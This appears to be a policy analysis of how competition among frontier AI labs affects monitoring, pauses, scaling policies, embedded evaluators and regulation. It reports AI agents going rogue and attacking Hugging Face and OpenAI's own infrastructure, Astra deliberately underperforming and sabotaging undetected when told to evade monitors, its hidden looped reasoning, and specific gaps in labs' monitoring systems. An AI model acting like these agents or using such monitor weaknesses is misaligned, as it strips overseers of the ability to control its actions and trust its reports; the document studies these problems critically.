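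When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, it extended monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all customer use in which the model has tools. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says this takes significant computing power. After the automatic shutdown failed in September, the company also built a new way to stop its agents. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, it can now cut off a research workload's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

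OpenAI acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) that its requirements slow releases. It gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it had held back, and reported that it now monitors every internal deployment that uses tools.

Even so, OpenAI protected its next product from the delay. Altman said in August that the slowdown would affect later releases and he still expected to ship new models soon. Astra came out 16 days after the company announced the pause. GPT-6.2 Astra followed 11 weeks later, despite the second pause and the decision to hold back GPT-6.1. Customers saw a fairly normal schedule, and most of the delay fell on work that a rival couldn't easily see.

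Some outside observers doubted that OpenAI could keep this up alone. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, said that slowing down voluntarily worsens a lab's position in the race, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Nick Moës of The Future Society, a nonprofit, thought OpenAI risked being "replaced by Anthropic" if it kept slowing down while its rivals did not. Hobbhahn also said outsiders find it hard to tell whether a lab's pause is sincere. Rivals have the same difficulty, and a lab that might match a real pause has little reason to match one it can't verify.

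### What Anthropic kept going

In August, four days before OpenAI announced its slowdown, Anthropic published a risk report that raised its estimate of the danger from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Axios reported that Anthropic was not slowing development broadly and that its staff were using the unreleased Model 2 heavily. One analyst told Axios that if Anthropic kept going while the others slowed down, it would most likely reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) first.

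Anthropic replied that it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release, that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary, and that its commitment to safety had not changed. Anthropic had paused some of its own training too, so the two companies differed less than it seemed at the time. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI stopped all frontier work, and both were preparing to sell shares to the public.

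Anthropic's decision is weak evidence that competition made it careless. A lab with better safeguards has less reason to pause, and OpenAI's agents had done more damage. But Anthropic was also less sure of its assessment than before, and it acknowledged that its most concrete tests could no longer measure improvements in its models' abilities. A company with no rivals might have waited for better tests before using Model 2 so widely.

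### Staff who left

Several people responsible for safety or ethics left OpenAI in 2026. Axios lists Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems; Joshua Achiam, the chief futurist, who had earlier led work on the company's mission; Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams; and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who stayed less than a year. Axios doesn't give their reasons, so the departures alone don't show that they objected to the company's pace.

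Other staff who resigned from frontier labs did say that the companies were not acting responsibly. Their views deserve some weight, since they had seen more than outsiders and gave up well-paid jobs. But people who stayed may have seen the same evidence and disagreed, and a resignation can't show how much a lab should have spent on checks. OpenAI responds to such criticism by saying that it pauses training and holds back models when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

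Checking can also become harder when experienced safety staff leave, because fewer people can judge a difficult alarm before the deadline to pause a run. The lab then has to accept longer waits or more mistakes until it has trained replacements.

### A cheaper model that is harder to read

Astra's design shows how competition can weaken a check even while a lab spends more on monitoring. An ordinary reasoning model writes out its reasoning steps, which a monitor can read. A "looped" model feeds the output of a group of layers back through those same layers several times before writing anything, so part of its reasoning stays in numbers that people can't read.

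OpenAI used loops in part of Astra. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* (Kahn, 2026) describes studies showing that the method can match an ordinary model's performance with 50% to 90% less computing power. Hidden reasoning is also harder for a competitor to copy by training its own model on Astra's outputs.

These savings could be larger than the amount of computing used for monitoring. If agents use 100 units of computing and their monitors use 20, a design that halved the agents' computing would save 50 units, two and a half times what the monitors use, provided the monitors read as much text as before. Astra's own saving was probably smaller, because OpenAI limited its use of loops. But a lab that refused the design to keep its agents' reasoning readable could give up far more computing power than its monitors use.

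Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said the company appeared to have crossed one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, called the choice "potentially reckless" and noted that investigators had relied on the agents' written reasoning to learn what happened at Hugging Face. Several experts worried less about Astra than about rivals copying the method and taking it further.

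Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company had limited the loops to keep Astra's reasoning legible. He expected factors other than design to make reasoning harder to monitor, and said keeping it monitorable was a core goal of the company's research. Daniel Kokotajlo answered that others might go further even if OpenAI did not, and urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard.

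OpenAI's own tests found that monitors could learn less from Astra's reasoning than from GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra was better at controlling what it wrote and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform, and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks, without being detected. OpenAI did not link the decline to the loops, and it found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary text.

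The company also reported that Astra was better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. That is encouraging, but if Astra reveals less in its reasoning, the monitors may have missed some of its misbehaviour.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Under Anthropic's earlier safety policies, if a model passed a certain level of capability, the company had to put specified safeguards in place before training or deploying models further, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, replaced this with one list of what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies and another of what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic does not promise to follow the industry list if other companies don't.

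Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. Tests often could not show whether a model had passed a threshold. Governments had moved slowly and were prioritizing competitiveness. A company acting alone might also be unable to put in place some of the safeguards needed for later models, such as protection against theft by the most capable state hackers. Anthropic could have defined the later safeguards loosely enough to meet them, but it thought that would defeat the purpose of the policy.

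The company also argues that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. It said this situation had not yet arisen but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic's current promises about competitors are in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. The promises about delay apply to "highly capable" models, which have crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research.

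| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | To delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has strong safety measures | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and to delay until it can |
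| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A competitor is close behind and has weaker safety measures | No specific promise |

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi considers the last row the most likely case. He expects Anthropic to proceed in that situation as long as it considers its own safeguards sufficiently better than the competitor's. He also objects that the old policy was valuable because it would have forced the company to act even if doing so hurt its interests.

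In April, after his critique, Anthropic added a statement to its policy that it would strongly consider pausing even in situations its promises don't cover. The policy also makes it harder to use rivals as an excuse. If Anthropic's decision to proceed depends heavily on the argument that others would create the risk anyway, both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report. The company must also publish how its safeguards compare with competitors'.

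OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a narrower clause. If another developer builds or releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared.

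Two labs following OpenAI's rule could not keep weakening their safeguards in response to each other, since each would have to keep stronger safeguards than the other. But if a third lab had almost no safeguards, both could still lower theirs close to its level, provided they judged that the overall risk would barely rise.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) says more generally that some protections help society only if every relevant developer provides them. It recommends exceptional security against theft for models that could fully automate a team of the company's AI researchers, but adds that the whole field must adopt it. The company may accept weaker security than the framework recommends if that matches what other developers apply to similar models. The framework requires safeguards that reduce the risk to an acceptable level before the company uses such a model in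 high-risk internal work, but does not require them for further development of the model.

### Would the promises hold when speed matters most?

Anthropic's strongest promise applies only while it is clearly ahead, so its lead limits how long it would have to delay. If it stopped all progress with a three-month lead, its rival would catch up in three months. If it considered a lead of less than a month insignificant, the promise would stop applying after two months. A lab two weeks ahead would probably never have to delay.

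The promise also requires clear evidence about what competitors are about to build. That evidence will be hard to get when labs use their best models internally without releasing them, as Anthropic did with Model 2. The promise to match competitors' safety is also fragile, because it stops applying if even one lab near the frontier is careless.

Anthropic may soon have to decide whether these promises apply. One way to cross its threshold is for AI to progress at twice the rate the company would expect without significant help from AI, with automation a substantial cause and further acceleration likely. METR's October estimate of 1.9 times is close to that, but METR used a different baseline, so its estimate can't establish whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. In July, Anthropic clarified that it would not consider the threshold crossed if overall progress stayed constant, even if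 progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. Anthropic could therefore depend heavily on automated research before its promises took effect.

OpenAI's written rule is firmer. If a model reaches the "Critical" level of self-improvement, the company must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. One way to reach that level is to sustain a pace of about one generation of progress every four weeks for several months. At that pace, a two-week pause like the one in August would delay the company by half a generation of progress, and a rival with similar agents could use the time to get ahead.

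The only public test of a Critical threshold has been for cyberattacks. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after determining that the model might have reached that threshold. It justified the release by citing its own new protections rather than a competitor's behaviour, which counts in its favour. But the company was writing those protections while it had a product waiting for release, and it has said that it will rewrite the framework too.

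The checks that labs have promised or adopted without conditions about rivals, such as OpenAI's monitors and Anthropic's plan to log its development work, are mostly automated. A lab can probably keep these in a close race, because a rival that skipped them would gain only a few per cent in speed. Labs are much less likely to keep long delays and human approval of every important step. These would slow research most when agents were doing nearly all of it, and the written promises allow a lab to drop them if a careless rival is close behind.

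## Could rules or agreements make every lab bear the same cost?

Anthropic makes its own researchers wait 14 days before they use a new frontier model to help build later ones, and it wants the law to make every lab wait 60 to 90 days. Chief executive Dario Amodei gave both figures in an essay on 30 November 2026, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The wait gives people time to study a model before researchers use it this way, and safety work is exempt. So Anthropic is willing to wait four to six times as long if its rivals have to wait too.

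When every lab slows down by the same fraction, their order stays the same. If a rule slows every lab by 21%, a leader three months ahead keeps a lead of three months' worth of progress at the old speed, and the runner-up needs 3.8 months instead of three to reach the leader's current position. But any lab could gain by secretly skipping the checks, so a shared rule needs a common definition of the required checks and a way to verify that each lab runs them. It also has to cover foreign rivals, or the labs that follow it will lose ground to them.

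The cost of a waiting period depends on how much each new model helps. Suppose a lab finishes a model every *T* days, each model speeds up research by a fraction *g*, and researchers wait *W* days before using it. The lab then loses

*gW* / [(1 + *g*)*T*]

of its speed. The table assumes a new model every 90 days.

| Wait | Speed lost if each model makes research 20% faster | Speed lost if each model doubles the speed of research |
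|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 3% | 8% |
| 60 days | 11% | 33% |
| 90 days | 17% | 50% |

Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a reactor. The numbers fit this comparison, because the rule slows a lab only a little when its models improve slowly, but a lot when each new model transforms its research.

For the same reason, a common rule would not slow every lab equally. In the earlier examples, five days of human checks per 100 days of work reduced speed by 21% at a lab that agents had made 5.3 times as fast, but by only 8% at a lab they had made 1.7 times as fast. The first lab would stay ahead, but its speed would fall from 3.2 times the second lab's to 2.7 times.

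### An accord with no common test

The American labs have the beginnings of a shared standard. On 29 September 2026, executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers: controls that monitor models in training and in use, an internal team that tests those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that oversees the rest.

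Each company still makes the expensive decisions itself. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or single testing method, though the companies will meet regularly to set standards. For now, a lab that monitors a tenth of its computing power and one that monitors all of it could both claim to comply.

The accord is also voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described self-policing as part of the bargain, along with pressing ahead and projecting optimism.

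### Evaluators inside the building

The accord's third layer, the outside evaluator, could also verify that labs are complying, which a shared rule needs. Evaluators have mostly tested models through the same kind of access that customers have. That lets them learn what a model can do, but not whether a lab's monitors check what its agents are doing.

In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators have access to a lab's internal systems, staff and documents that is similar to an employee's, and they usually work in the lab's offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by the research group GovAI, compares this to inspections in banking, nuclear power and meat production. Labs have hosted only a few embedded assessments so far.

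| Assessment | Evaluators | Length | What they examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, March 2026 | 1 | 3 weeks | Part of the system that monitors internal agents |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July and August | 3 | 6 days on site | The behaviour of the agents that attacked Hugging Face |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, 21 July to 11 August | 2 | 3 weeks | The monitoring of internal agents |
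| Apollo Research at OpenAI, agreed in November | 6 | 4 months | Whether models could covertly work against their developers |

The first was cheap. Three weeks of one person's time costs about $29,000 at the $500,000 a year assumed earlier for an engineer. Besides the bug that left sub-agents unreviewed, METR's evaluator found that changing a single setting could make Anthropic's system misclassify an agent's traffic, making a monitor much less likely to read it. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so an outside tester would probably never have found it.

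The investigation of the Hugging Face attack took far more computing power. OpenAI and the evaluators had planned two days on site, but the first data had gaps, so OpenAI invited the team back twice to examine more data. Perrigo (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* that the evaluators used an estimated $400,000 in credits for OpenAI's models. If all three evaluators were there on all six days, that is about $22,000 per person per day, close to what OpenAI's heaviest agent users consumed in October.

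The outside evaluators relied mainly on models that were not independent of OpenAI, because they could not read so many transcripts themselves. AI agents similar to the ones under investigation did much of the analysis behind METR's 91-page *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, called the agents doing the analysis "very credulous" and said the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed them.

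OpenAI also decided what the investigators could examine. The investigation focused on 7 to 13 July. It excluded earlier incidents in training, the later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure and the company's planned repairs, according to METR's opening statement, reproduced in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The team could not question the model behind most of the activity because OpenAI had cut off access to it, even for its own researchers. METR stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions except where the report noted it.

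Evaluators got deeper access in the exercise that began on 21 July, but the public learned less from it. Two researchers worked under escort, on OpenAI devices that never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators were not free to disclose where, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The summary still included a figure that labs rarely publish. The researchers estimated that when agents inside OpenAI ran on GPT-5.5 or a stronger model, only 75% to 94% of their traffic could be selected for review by a monitor, CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports. The evaluators have not verified the repairs that OpenAI says it has made since.

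METR also examined several companies at once for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they monitored those models. The report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. An exercise like this puts roughly the same burden on every participant, and METR designed it to be repeated. But each company approved what METR could disclose about it, and any of them could decline to take part next time.

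### What the chief executives promised

Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, whatever other labs did. The evaluators would verify that the company followed its safety measures, report on incidents and assess models during training, according to The Tribune's *Must slow the pace down* (2026). Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that they would have desks, badges, company computers, direct access to employees, and the right to publish without Anthropic's editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive information but not findings that were merely unfavourable.

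OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar promise the same day. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have expressed general support for the idea.

OpenAI signed its first agreements on 16 November, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out rules for an on-site workspace, disputes, conversations with employees and cooling-off periods. Apollo's team of six will spend four months inside OpenAI, which is about 100 person-weeks, or eight times the total for the three earlier assessments in the table. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will study the internals of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four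 firms*.

These projects are useful, but they give evaluators much less access than an employee has. thezvi notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the evaluators cannot read the company's Slack messages, can talk only to certain staff, and will not check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can report the refusal. OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase and says the rules balance deep access against security and confidentiality.

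### The October dismissals

An embedded evaluator depends on employees who are willing to talk. On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that he was told the problem was how he had communicated with it. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

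All three had worked closely on METR's Hugging Face investigation, according to thezvi. Outsiders cannot judge who is right, because the messages at issue are confidential. A company that opens its offices to evaluators needs rules about what staff may share, and employees can break those rules with good intentions. But whatever the reason for the dismissals, they could make other employees more careful around evaluators, who would then need more time and learn less. The three said in a letter that they feared a chilling effect on open disagreement about safety.

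Balesni has since said that in the week he left, he saw outside auditors negotiating with OpenAI for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer. He and the other two regard the November agreements as a retreat from that promise.

### What hosting evaluators takes

Money is unlikely to be the obstacle. Six people at $500,000 a year each would cost $1 million for four months. If they used computing power at the same daily rate as the Hugging Face investigators, that would add $11 million to $12 million, or about two and a half hours of OpenAI's revenue.

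Most of the burdens that Charnock and colleagues describe are of other kinds. A lab has to vet the evaluators, supply computers and supervised rooms, and escort visitors around sensitive systems, which takes time from its engineers, security staff, lawyers and managers. Much of this resembles taking on a new employee. Standard contracts would reduce the work, as would having one employee coordinate each assessment. Labs could also use some of the evidence in reports that the law already requires.

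Labs worry more about their secrets. An evaluator who overhears a conversation about training methods could later take a job with a competitor. Charnock and colleagues suggest cooling-off periods, like the one-year restriction on certain senior American bank examiners, and note that lab employees can often move straight to a rival. An evaluator bound by a strict enough rule might therefore pose less risk than a lab employee.

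Evaluators may also find something that embarrasses the company or exposes it to lawsuits. While assessments are voluntary, a lab that admits evaluators takes a risk that a more secretive rival avoids. That risk itself puts the lab at a competitive disadvantage, which would largely disappear if every lab had to admit evaluators.

Qualified people are the scarcest resource. Permanent teams of six at Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI would need 30 experienced evaluators. Few organisations have any, and those that do would have to take them away from research and tests of new models. Investigating incidents would require more people. California's attorney general has sued OpenAI over what he calls a loss of control, and described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents, according to ITPro. If each took as much time on site as METR's investigation, all 80 would take one person about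 six working years. Most were probably much smaller, and METR proposes that companies log every incident but investigate only the most serious in depth.

Charnock and colleagues want assessments to run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The assessments would start with monitoring, agents' permissions, and model alignment. Serious concerns would go to the board and, if nothing else worked, to the government.

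### What the law requires for internal use

Some laws already cover labs' internal use of AI, but they mostly require reporting. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to hire a third party each year to audit whether they comply with the law. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to have qualified independent evaluators test their models.

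None of these provisions specifies what share of its agents' activity a lab must monitor or which actions must wait for approval. Two labs could both send California their summaries on time while one spent ten times as much as the other on checks. A lab that must follow the framework it publishes also has a reason to publish a modest one. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi recounts that Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy, has criticised Anthropic for writing a separate compliance framework with nothing binding about internal deployment.

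Public disclosure also has gaps. Platformer notes that OpenAI did not have to publish as much as it did about the Hugging Face attack. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a co-sponsor of the proposed FRONTIER Act, wants Congress to require reports of such incidents.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to imposing the same checks on every American lab. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. As of 4 December 2026 it was a discussion draft with one Republican backer, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law, which means June 2028 at the earliest. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release,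 which would do less about internal use. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Congress has passed none of the three.

If labs were liable for the damage their agents did, they would have a reason to choose the checks that prevented the most harm for the least delay. Unlike with inspections, a regulator would not need to know which checks those were. But liability only works if the damage can be traced to the lab, and a company cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth.

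### Pacing one lab or all of them

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories asked for the ability to slow down but did not say when it should be used.

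In August Anthropic, some of whose leaders had signed, distinguished two meanings of "pacing." Within a company, it means repeatedly choosing safety over speed when the two conflict. Across the field, it means processes that keep competitors from lowering one another's standards, which would require government and industry to work together. Anthropic described its own pauses as the first kind and said the world would benefit from a lawful, verifiable way to do the second as soon as possible.

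Anthropic's latest pause shows why it would like other labs to pause too. It has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei called that "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, Freedom Bunker reports.

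Competitors who agree to go slower may be breaking competition law. Amodei therefore wants the US government to grant an antitrust waiver so that labs in democratic countries can agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress. After that, he wants democracies to seek agreements with authoritarian governments.

*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposes a way for a government to pace automated AI research. The government would identify which kinds of this research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A lab that crossed a threshold would have an incentive to move chips and staff out of that work and into safety research, protection for society or new uses for existing models. Progress under such a rule could still be much faster than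 it is today.

A lab would lose less by slowing down if its chips kept earning money or producing safety research. It might accept a long pause in its riskiest work if it could sell the spare computing power to customers.

Fist and colleagues make 23 recommendations that they think would be worthwhile even if the risks turn out to be small. One is a budget of at least $84 million a year, about 0.2% of OpenAI's annual revenue, for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body. They also want companies to share data on how automated their research is, and government and industry to build a data centre whose activity outsiders can fully verify. In August, Fist and colleagues treated the case for pacing as uncertain, and independent benchmarks from Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration. METR's November finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed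 strengthens the case for pacing.

### Can anyone verify a speed limit?

Amodei compares his speed limit to the SALT treaties, which capped American and Soviet nuclear missiles. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion piece, objects that satellites could count missiles, whereas a data centre training a model's successor looks from outside like one answering users' questions. It adds that the 1963 test ban covered nuclear explosions in the air, in space and under water but left out underground ones, which other countries could not reliably detect.

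An evaluator embedded in a lab can verify some of these checks much more easily than a rate of progress. The evaluator can see whether monitors are running, what share of traffic they read, and whether the lab has held a new model for its full waiting period. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators could eventually verify promises about pacing in this way. Evaluators would still have trouble proving that a lab had no hidden project, and METR's experience at OpenAI shows how much depends on the access they get. But a shared rule about monitoring could work with today's evaluators, while a limit on the speed of self-improvement would need a measure that nobody has agreed on.

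No such evaluators work inside Chinese labs. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at six to 12 months at most. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (3 December 2026) that the best Chinese model with downloadable weights was only about three months behind the best public closed models.

How much this matters depends on the check. Automated monitoring slows research so little that years of it would not use up a three-month lead, so competition with China is a poor reason for American labs to refuse it. Long waits and human approvals could use up the same lead within months. A strict American rule would therefore need either Chinese participation or some other way to preserve the lead.

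Amodei and the Institute for Progress both favour tighter controls on chip exports and action against distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's outputs. The New Indian Express sees a tension in asking the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. It cites a model of a two-player race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which the outcome depends on the gap between the players, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control and whether the prize exists. In one outcome, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up. The laggard stops sprinting if it comes to fear a catastrophe more, but a shortage of chips does not have that effect. By that logic, sharing data about incidents with Beijing might do more for an agreement than another round of export controls. The Institute for Progress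 also wants the US and Chinese governments to draft joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify them.

### Who watches the evaluators and the regulators?

Evaluators who rely on a lab's goodwill may hesitate to criticise it. "You have to stay on their good side," Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. He thinks testing periods are short and access is limited because companies let evaluators in voluntarily. Commercial ties can add to the pressure. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before appointing it as an assessor, and Goodfire turned the offer down.

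If a law guaranteed access, evaluators would no longer have to please the labs, but whoever wrote and enforced the law would gain power. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complained that Amodei wrote at length about aligning AI but didn't discuss aligning the officials who could switch it off. He also expects large labs to write rules that suit them and keep newcomers out. The economist George Stigler argued more generally, decades ago, that industries tend to obtain regulation that benefits them.

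Anthropic's own lobbying has given critics an example. In the autumn of 2026, a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress leaked. It was stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others, but it would have overridden significant parts of state law. thezvi judged that it was not clearly better than passing nothing. According to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei opposed broad federal preemption of state law in his November essay and offered his principles for legislation as a minimum.

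One of the Institute for Progress's criteria for any policy is that it should avoid a regulatory apparatus that people are likely to misuse. A narrow rule would leave less room for misuse. An official who can only confirm that a lab's monitors read a fixed share of agent activity has much less discretion to favour one company over another than an official who decides when a lab may start its next training run. The narrow rule would also cost labs less to follow, but it would not help with a model that the monitors cannot interpret.
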